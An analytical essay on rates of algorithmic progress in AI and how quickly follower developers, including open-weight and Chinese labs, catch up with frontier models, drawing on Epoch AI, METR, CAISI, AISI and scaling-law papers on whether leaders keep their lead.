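Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because observing it requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress directly would mean training a model with older methods and today's compute budget. Nobody does this, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

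Epoch AI's review includes a December 2025 estimate of catch-up progress by Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of that line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

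The slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. An average weighted towards the levels with better data was 57×. After considering other research, Scher estimated 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it using roughly a tenth of the training compute.

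One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which would be unusually easy to catch up with because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without these two models and got a weighted average of 44× and an unchanged median of 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim.

Other objections were stronger. Newer models may score well because their developers trained them with benchmarks in mind, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so some of the compute needed has moved from training to use. Scher replied that running a model usually costs little compared with what a malicious actor could spend, so it matters more whether the model can do the task at all. The critic thought those costs would matter for the most demanding tasks.

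Another complaint was that the slopes varied widely. Many of the lines rest on only a handful of models, and Epoch AI gives an example of how this can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and had used about a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that comparison implies a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Scher conceded that the exact annual rate was unreliable but said that even the low end of the range was mostly above 3× a year, the figure many people had been using. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a particular score, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

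Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a more statistical route. Benchmarks become useless for comparison once every new model gets nearly full marks, so the researchers placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula predicts a model's score from the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

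Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness for each benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers then estimated how much capability rises with compute within a family of similar models and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Their main result was 6× a year, but it is sensitive to the slope for compute, which they estimated from only three generations of Meta's Llama models.

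| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Prediction error after initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | The same, rebuilt from known inventions at the compute of leading models | 2.1× | Not given as a yearly range |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks, without distilled models | 6× | 2× to 50× |
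| Scher | Least compute needed for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, including later training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last row is Epoch AI's best guess after reviewing the other rows, with an 80% interval. Epoch AI calls the evidence shoddy and says the numbers might change from day to day.

The older 3× and Scher's 20× could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. The 3× measures gains in prediction error from the first stage of training, using data that end in 2023, before reasoning training. Epoch AI attributes a gain of about 10× on difficult science and mathematics tests to early reasoning models, which hardly shows up in prediction error. Scher's figure includes such gains, everything that followers get from distillation, and any improvement limited to test scores.

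Another weakness of several of the statistical estimates is that they assume all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but Mertens and colleagues found very large differences between developers. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made the 2024 paper's estimated rate as much as nine times faster than the true one.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, any single yearly figure for progress is harder to interpret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built in the same way. Their efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers, which means no yearly progress. The apparent progress comes from using an old invention at ever larger scale, so a follower whose budget stays small gets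 none of it.

How long a leader stays ahead depends heavily on the rate chosen. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need a little over four years to repeat a capability if efficiency improves 3× a year, two years at 10× and about a year and a half at 20×, before counting cheaper hardware. The catch-up rates are the least certain, but they are the relevant ones for questions about how existing capabilities spread. Using them to predict how fast the best models will improve would be a mistake, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

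### Secret methods and AI-assisted research

A method that only one company knows has the same effect as a larger budget for that company. If the method cuts compute needs tenfold and public methods improve 10× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival using public methods will need about a year to make up the difference, assuming the leader finds nothing new. If the leader keeps finding new methods, the rival stays behind even though public methods keep improving.

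Companies evidently think their methods are worth hiding. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

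METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

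The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. That could mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation for the speed-up, which is that Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning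 models. On this reading, part of the apparent effect of AI on research speed at a leading company comes from a method spreading from one leader to another. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably had more influence in late 2025 than they do now.

Evidence from Google DeepMind is also mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some of the work, but people remained involved. A month later, DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that the laboratory's new head credited the recovery of its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Both statements can be true if automating some of the work improved the models without noticeably shortening the whole process. Otherwise one is wrong, and the executive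 had an obvious reason to give investors and customers an impressive explanation.

AI-assisted research could favour either leaders or followers. Anyone can pay to use a public model, and a small team may gain more from an AI research assistant than a company that already employs hundreds of researchers. But frontier developers can use their strongest models before anyone else, and they have the compute to test the ideas those models produce. If the best ideas are scale-dependent, frontier developers' advantage in testing them will be even larger.

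Secrecy also protects a model's training method better than its capabilities. When a company sells access to a model, customers can train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation, without knowing how the company trained the original. To prevent this, the company has to restrict access or keep the model for its own use. If it keeps the model to itself, it can still use it to speed up its research, while followers have no outputs to copy.

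## How soon followers reach a capability the leaders already have

A follower whose budget never grows can still reach a leader's capability by waiting for its cost to fall. Suppose the leader spends K dollars on the training run that first produces the capability. The follower can spend only K/R, so R is the ratio between their budgets. If the cost of repeating the capability falls by a factor of r every year, it is K/r^t after t years, and the follower can afford the run once that cost equals its budget:

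K / r^t = K / R, so r^t = R and t = ln R / ln r

Each rate in the table below combines a 1.4× yearly gain from cheaper hardware with a yearly gain from better algorithms. The algorithmic gain is 2.8× in the top row, as Gundlach and colleagues assume; 16× in the middle row, the median of Scher's estimates of catch-up progress; and 60× in the bottom row, close to Scher's weighted average.

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Budget 10 times smaller | Budget 100 times smaller | Budget 100,000 times smaller |
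|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9× | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 22.4× | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 84× | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | 2.6 years |

In the three-actor example, the secondary actor has a hundredth of the leader's budget and the individual has a hundred-thousandth. The wait grows with the logarithm of R, so each tenfold cut in budget adds 1.7 years at the slowest rate and about six months at the fastest. The individual therefore waits two and a half times as long as the secondary actor, with a thousandth of the budget.

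A follower that raises more money catches up sooner. If it doubles its budget every year, a hundredfold disadvantage lasts 1.2 years at the middle rate instead of 1.5. The full wait is longer, because the formula gives only the date on which the follower can afford the final training run. Epoch AI suggests allowing about three months for the run itself, and followers also need compute for experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they still have to spend money on research despite copying other companies' methods.

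### How far behind followers are in practice

Researchers usually measure how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Most give each model a single score for general ability and look up when a closed model first scored as high as the open one. Epoch AI uses its own capability index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and counts the days from the release of the first closed model that scored as high to the release of the open model's weights.

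The fit in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) implies that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months. It uses METR's estimates of the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and is 1.74 times as long for closed models as for open-weight models, which gives a lag of 5.5 × log2(1.74) months.

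CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates each model's ability with a formula similar to Ho and colleagues', but applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its tests include private benchmarks, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. In spring 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same approach to a newer open-weight model.

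The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models directly on two kinds of cyberattack test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has few such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity.

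| Source and date | Follower | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | 4 months |
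| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Chinese models, whether open-weight or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

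Small differences between these figures mean little, because the scores behind them are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, a leading model from the previous August, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 158.2. Kimi K2.6 might therefore be slightly worse than GPT-5 or slightly better than GPT-5.5.

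### Why small actors wait months and not years

Even at the fastest rate in the formula's table, an individual would wait more than two and a half years to train a model as capable as a leader's. The measured lags are much shorter because they are for companies, which have far more money than an individual, though these companies still spend far less than the leaders. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

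Individual training runs differ by similar amounts. Epoch AI's data include a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and a firmer one of 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. For an elevenfold difference in compute, the formula gives a lag of about ten and a half months if algorithms improve 16× a year, and seven months at 60×. One pair of models is not enough to determine the rate, especially when one compute figure is speculative and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower. But a lag of several months is about what one would expect from a company with a tenth of the leader's compute.

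Once such a company publishes its weights, everyone else needs only enough compute to run the model. An individual's wait then depends on the budget of the best-funded company willing to publish and on any delay before it does so, which varies. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights 11 days later. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work.

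Running a published model is cheap compared with training one. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

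The largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, so most people would have to rent a server or pay a hosting company. Models small enough for a consumer graphics chip take longer to match the performance of frontier models, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they did so within a year.

This route depends on a few companies' decisions, which can change. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed one. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu went the other way and began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success. By Raschka's figures, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier. Without Chinese releases, it would have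 been Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

Followers can get a leader's capabilities even sooner by paying for access or stealing the model. Paying customers get them the day the model goes on sale, within the limits the provider sets, and a thief might not have to wait for a release. Controls on training compute don't affect either route.

### How much distillation contributes

A follower can train its own model on the outputs of a leader's model. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to pass on much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller models. Followers may be getting far more data than that from American companies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone could have collected about 100 billion tokens from more than 10 million exchanges.

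Estimating how distillation might change the wait requires a rate of efficiency gains that excludes it, such as Ho and colleagues' 6× a year. Cheaper hardware raises that rate to 8.4×, at which a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about 13 months. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, in line with Epoch AI's several-fold estimate, the follower's effective disadvantage falls from 10× to 3.3× and the wait falls to just under seven months, which is within the range of the measured lags.

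For a model with broad abilities, the saving from distillation could easily be smaller than the several-fold estimate. Part of the evidence for that estimate is Olmo 3, an open-weight model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. The student model's size also matters. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while a model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Followers that want strong reasoning across many tasks probably still have to do their own large-scale reasoning training.

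Followers can also come close to a leader's capability by copying ideas alone. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind. The team's system scored 80.3 on a standard test, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2.

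### Looking back and looking ahead

All the measured lags give the time since a leader first had the capability a follower has now. People preparing for misuse need to know how long followers will take to reach the leader's current capability. For a dangerous capability, this second lag determines the critical period, and nobody can measure it until followers have caught up.

The time since the leader reached a follower's current level can differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. These two lags are equal if followers retrace the leader's path with a constant delay, but they differ if the delay changes, for instance because the leader's latest advance is harder to copy than earlier ones. In May 2026, open-weight models were four months, or 8 points, behind on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI reports that the frontier had risen by an average of only 14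 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that pace would need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both lags for Kimi K3 in July. Its score on Epoch AI's index fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which put the backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 took Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April, and extended the trend lines to see when a Chinese model would match it. The line for Chinese models as a whole gave March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own, steeper line gave late December 2026, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval that began on 7 November.

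Moonshot seems to have done slightly better than that. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, surpassed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses, and scaling01 had put Fable 5 only a point below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. If the result holds on both indexes, Moonshot took about seven months to catch up. That is less time than the forecast predicted, but more than the four to five months that past gaps would have suggested in July.

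AISI gives a similar warning about its own figures. It measured a lag of 4 to 7 months by comparing open-weight models with closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen.

### Why the measured lags are too short

Benchmarks can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Both train models with benchmarks in mind, but followers appear to do it more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models, whereas CAISI found it was eight months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

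The same pattern appears across a wider range of tests. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark, such as 40%, and an open-weight model passing it. In 2026, this lag is 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped closed models pass a given score earlier.

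Sources disagreed most about how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leaders. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of building web pages. On Artificial Analysis's main index, scaling01 found a backward-looking lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, less than a third of the lag on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included none on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks in a way that weakened its performance elsewhere. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

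Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in tests of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. In 41 tasks based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a model trained on their outputs would see few good examples. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that a follower can trail by a wide margin and still be dangerous to a poorly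 defended network.

Measured lags also leave out the time a leader's model spends inside the company before release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5's public release. The lag is 280 days if counted from February, provided that the version employees used then was already as capable as Fable 5.

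Keeping a model unreleased lengthens the period in which only the leader can use a capability. Defenders benefit from that extra time only if the leader tells them what is coming or gives them early access. The leader's technical advantage is not necessarily larger than it looks, because followers have unreleased models too.

A few errors have the opposite effect. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, whereas a determined attacker might spend weeks adapting one, which could make it somewhat more capable than its score suggests.

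### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest case that the lag is shrinking. They divide recent years into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the first era, when the leading models mainly answered questions, open-weight models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023. The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning model, which an updated DeepSeek R1 matched eight and a half months later. The third began with Opus 4.5, which could work reliably as an agent, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each era.

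Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which model the lag is measured from. Followers took six months to catch up with GPT-5.2, a closed model from the start of the third era that did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Matching the first model of an era is also different from matching the current leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and launched Mythos Preview. Followers may be getting faster only at copying a new method once a leader has shown that it works.

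Other evidence conflicts on how the lag is changing. AISI's estimate for cyberattacks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, but Barry's was 6–7 months in October. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If these rates continued, open-weight models would catch up within a year. CAISI's trend lines show a roughly steady gap of eight months between American and Chinese models. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

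When progress speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months can also mean a growing difference in ability. thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but at a time when each month brought more progress. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did until late 2025, a three-month lag behind Anthropic on those tasks now represents about as much progress as a six-month lag did then.

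## Whether the largest spenders keep their lead

The size of a lead is how much better the leader's model is at a given moment, not how many months ahead it is. Pilz and colleagues expect that difference to grow, because the leaders' budgets rise faster than anyone else's. Gundlach and colleagues expect it to shrink eventually, because additional compute improves performance less and less, so even a model trained on a small fixed budget comes close to the best in the world. Both papers start from a performance curve that rises with compute and flattens, but they disagree about what matters on that curve.

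### Budgets that grow faster than the followers'

AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and Pilz and colleagues find that the largest investors accounted for most of that growth. The reported costs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply that OpenAI's spending grew about 2.8-fold a year. In the three-actor example, a leader whose budget grew at that rate would gain about 0.45 points a year on a follower whose budget stayed the same.

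According to the paper, this should last "for at least the near future", a limit set by the fact that no company can multiply its budget forever. The paper also acknowledges that if returns to compute diminish quickly, each efficiency gain will reduce the leaders' advantage. The widening gap therefore depends on the logarithmic score, which rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

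### The argument for convergence

Gundlach and colleagues instead measure the gap in loss between a leader whose spending grows every year and a "meek" follower that spends the same small sum every year. Both start with the same budget, which buys C0 operations. Hardware improves by a factor of g_h = 1.4 a year and algorithms by g_alg = 2.8, and both actors get these gains in full. The leader's spending grows by a factor of g_i = 3.57 a year. That figure is the fivefold yearly growth in compute used for the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022, divided by 1.4 to remove the growth due to cheaper hardware.

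Putting each actor's effective compute into the scaling law and subtracting gives the difference in loss after t years:

gap = A·((g_alg·g_h)^t·C0)^(−α) − A·((g_alg·g_h·g_i)^t·C0)^(−α)

The first term is the follower's error above the floor, L0, and the second is the leader's. L0 cancels out because both models learn from the same kind of text.

The gap starts at zero, widens as the leader pulls ahead, and then narrows. The leader soon removes most of the error that compute can remove and has little left to gain, while the follower still has plenty. The gap is largest when both losses are falling equally fast. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the date, which the paper calls the inflection time, although strictly it is a maximum:

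t = [1 / (α·ln g_i)] × ln[ln(g_alg·g_h·g_i) / ln(g_alg·g_h)]

The shared gains come to 3.92× a year and the leader's total gains to about 14×. With α = 0.155, a follower would face its largest disadvantage after (1 / 0.197) × ln(2.64 / 1.37), or about 3.3 years. The formula does not include the starting budget, so the time would be the same for a follower with $1 million as for one with $1,000.

The exponent matters much more. With α = 0.057, from the older work on scaling laws, the largest gap comes after about nine years. That estimate is probably too long, because the older fits left out the floor, which made the curve look flatter than it is.

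The equation gives the following results for a starting budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the paper's prices. The last column shows how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current one.

| Years since the start | Leader's spending | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
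| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The follower falls steadily further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. After ten years it is nearly five years behind, and its error above the floor is seven times the leader's, but both errors are so small that they differ by only 0.09. "Convergence" here means that the absolute difference in loss shrinks, even though the time lag and the ratio of the errors both grow.

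### What the result depends on

Faster spending cannot prevent the convergence, because no model can get below the floor. The gap between leader and follower cannot exceed the follower's distance from the floor, which in this example is 0.10 after ten years. A leader with unlimited compute would be only slightly further ahead than the leader in the table.

The leader in the table spends about $2 million in its sixth year, which is 2023 if the start is 2017, as in the paper. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 50 times that. Giving the leader 50 times more compute adds only about 0.03 to that year's gap. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that starting the leader with more money, or stopping growth in AI training after five years, makes little difference.

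The weaker assumption is that a follower with a fixed budget gets all the algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of that progress may have helped only large training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested small runs directly. They combined publicly known training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. Over the period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

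If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year instead of the assumed 2.8×. At that rate, the gap is largest after a little more than four years. This is good evidence for the meek case because the runs are about the size that $1,000 buys in the example, although benchmark scores at that scale are noisy. It also shows how much depends on the assumption that everyone trains on the same data. Leaders pay for data that followers cannot get, and a follower limited to public text might improve even more slowly.

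### Running a model instead of training one

Most people who want a capable model will run one that somebody else trained. Gundlach and colleagues therefore add a second follower, with a fixed budget of $10^−8 for each input or output token, or one cent per million tokens. They ask how good a model this follower can run.

The cost of running a model depends mainly on its number of parameters. The paper bases its rate of improvement on the falling price of using models of a given quality, and uses the slowest of several estimates, 9× a year. At that rate, the user can run an effectively nine times larger model each year. Developers who allocate compute well increase data in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute. The user's effective training compute therefore grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold a year, compared with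 14-fold for the leader. The gap closes much sooner than in the paper's model of training, and reaches zero once the user can afford to run the best existing model.

This counts some gains twice, because the better training that the factor of 2.8 represents also contributed to the fall in prices. The paper acknowledges the overlap and describes it as small. A larger problem is that the user can run only models that someone is willing to publish or sell.

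The model also leaves out reasoning, in which a system uses more compute on an answer to improve it. For reasoning, the paper relies on an earlier proposal that running compute and training compute multiply, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. More compute per answer would then lower loss along the same flattening curve, though the paper allows that large amounts of compute per answer might work differently.

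### What the data showed in 2025

Gundlach and colleagues tested the running-cost model with prices and scores from Artificial Analysis. They found that the best MMLU-Pro score overall and the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had converged quickly. Part of that convergence may come from MMLU-Pro itself, because the best models scored about 85% by early 2025, which left them little room to widen the gap.

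Evidence on training budgets was weaker. The researchers had no estimates of training compute, so they used the number of parameters instead. This number is available only for open-weight models, and it misleads when a developer trains a small model for unusually long or distils it from a larger one. The researchers call these data inconclusive, but tentatively, the gap between small models and the best ones appeared constant or growing. That is consistent with the theory. By the paper's estimate, models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier in 2023, so their disadvantage should keep growing until about 2027. However, the gap in the price-based comparison was largest in 2023–2024, earlier than the training model predicts.

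The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary for non-specialists, goes further and suggests that huge training budgets may already have delivered their biggest advantages. The 2025 data are too limited to support that.

### From loss to capability

If tiny differences in loss can separate models with very different abilities, a leader could be almost level in loss and still far ahead. Gundlach and colleagues offer a statistical argument against this. They calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer, who sees the probabilities both models assign, would need to tell with 95% confidence which model is better. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, so the models become harder to tell apart as the gap shrinks. In the example above, however, the observer needs 13 tokens when the gap is largest and still only about 80 after 15 years. A real user would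 need far more, but the difference is still detectable. They add that fewer tokens would be enough on specialised subjects.

When Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into MMLU scores, the leader's advantage again rises and then falls. The advantage lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row, though they considered no more than five.

Current AI agents take many more steps than that, so even small error rates matter a great deal. Suppose the follower fails on 2% of steps and the leader on 1%, and that errors are independent. On a 100-step task, the follower succeeds 13% of the time and the leader 37%. If both cut their error rates to a tenth, they succeed 82% and 90% of the time, and the gap shrinks from about 23 percentage points to 9. But at these lower error rates, the gap on a 1,000-step task is still about 23 points.

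The leader can always complete tasks about twice as long as the follower can, because this advantage depends on the ratio of their error rates, not the difference. If errors on a step fall in proportion to the error above the floor, the meek follower loses ground on this measure every year. The lead is therefore most likely to last on long tasks. Mozilla estimates a ratio of this kind, with closed models completing tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do.

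**Performance ceilings.** When performance on a task has a limit, followers catch up however much the leader spends. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement has almost no value. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings like this one from practical ceilings, where a model keeps improving but its user gains nothing. For example, a device that responds to a fixed set of voice commands does not benefit from recognising rare words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the leaders' advantage slowly disappears.

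The leaders may still keep their customers and dominate the market without having a better model. A company that builds its model into products people already use, as Google did with its chatbot, makes switching inconvenient, and it can use early profits to achieve economies of scale.

In algorithmic trading, a tiny speed advantage can win the whole trade. Pilz and colleagues put litigation and competition for people's attention in the same category, because success depends on outperforming an opponent. Leaders could keep winning in these areas with only a marginally better model.

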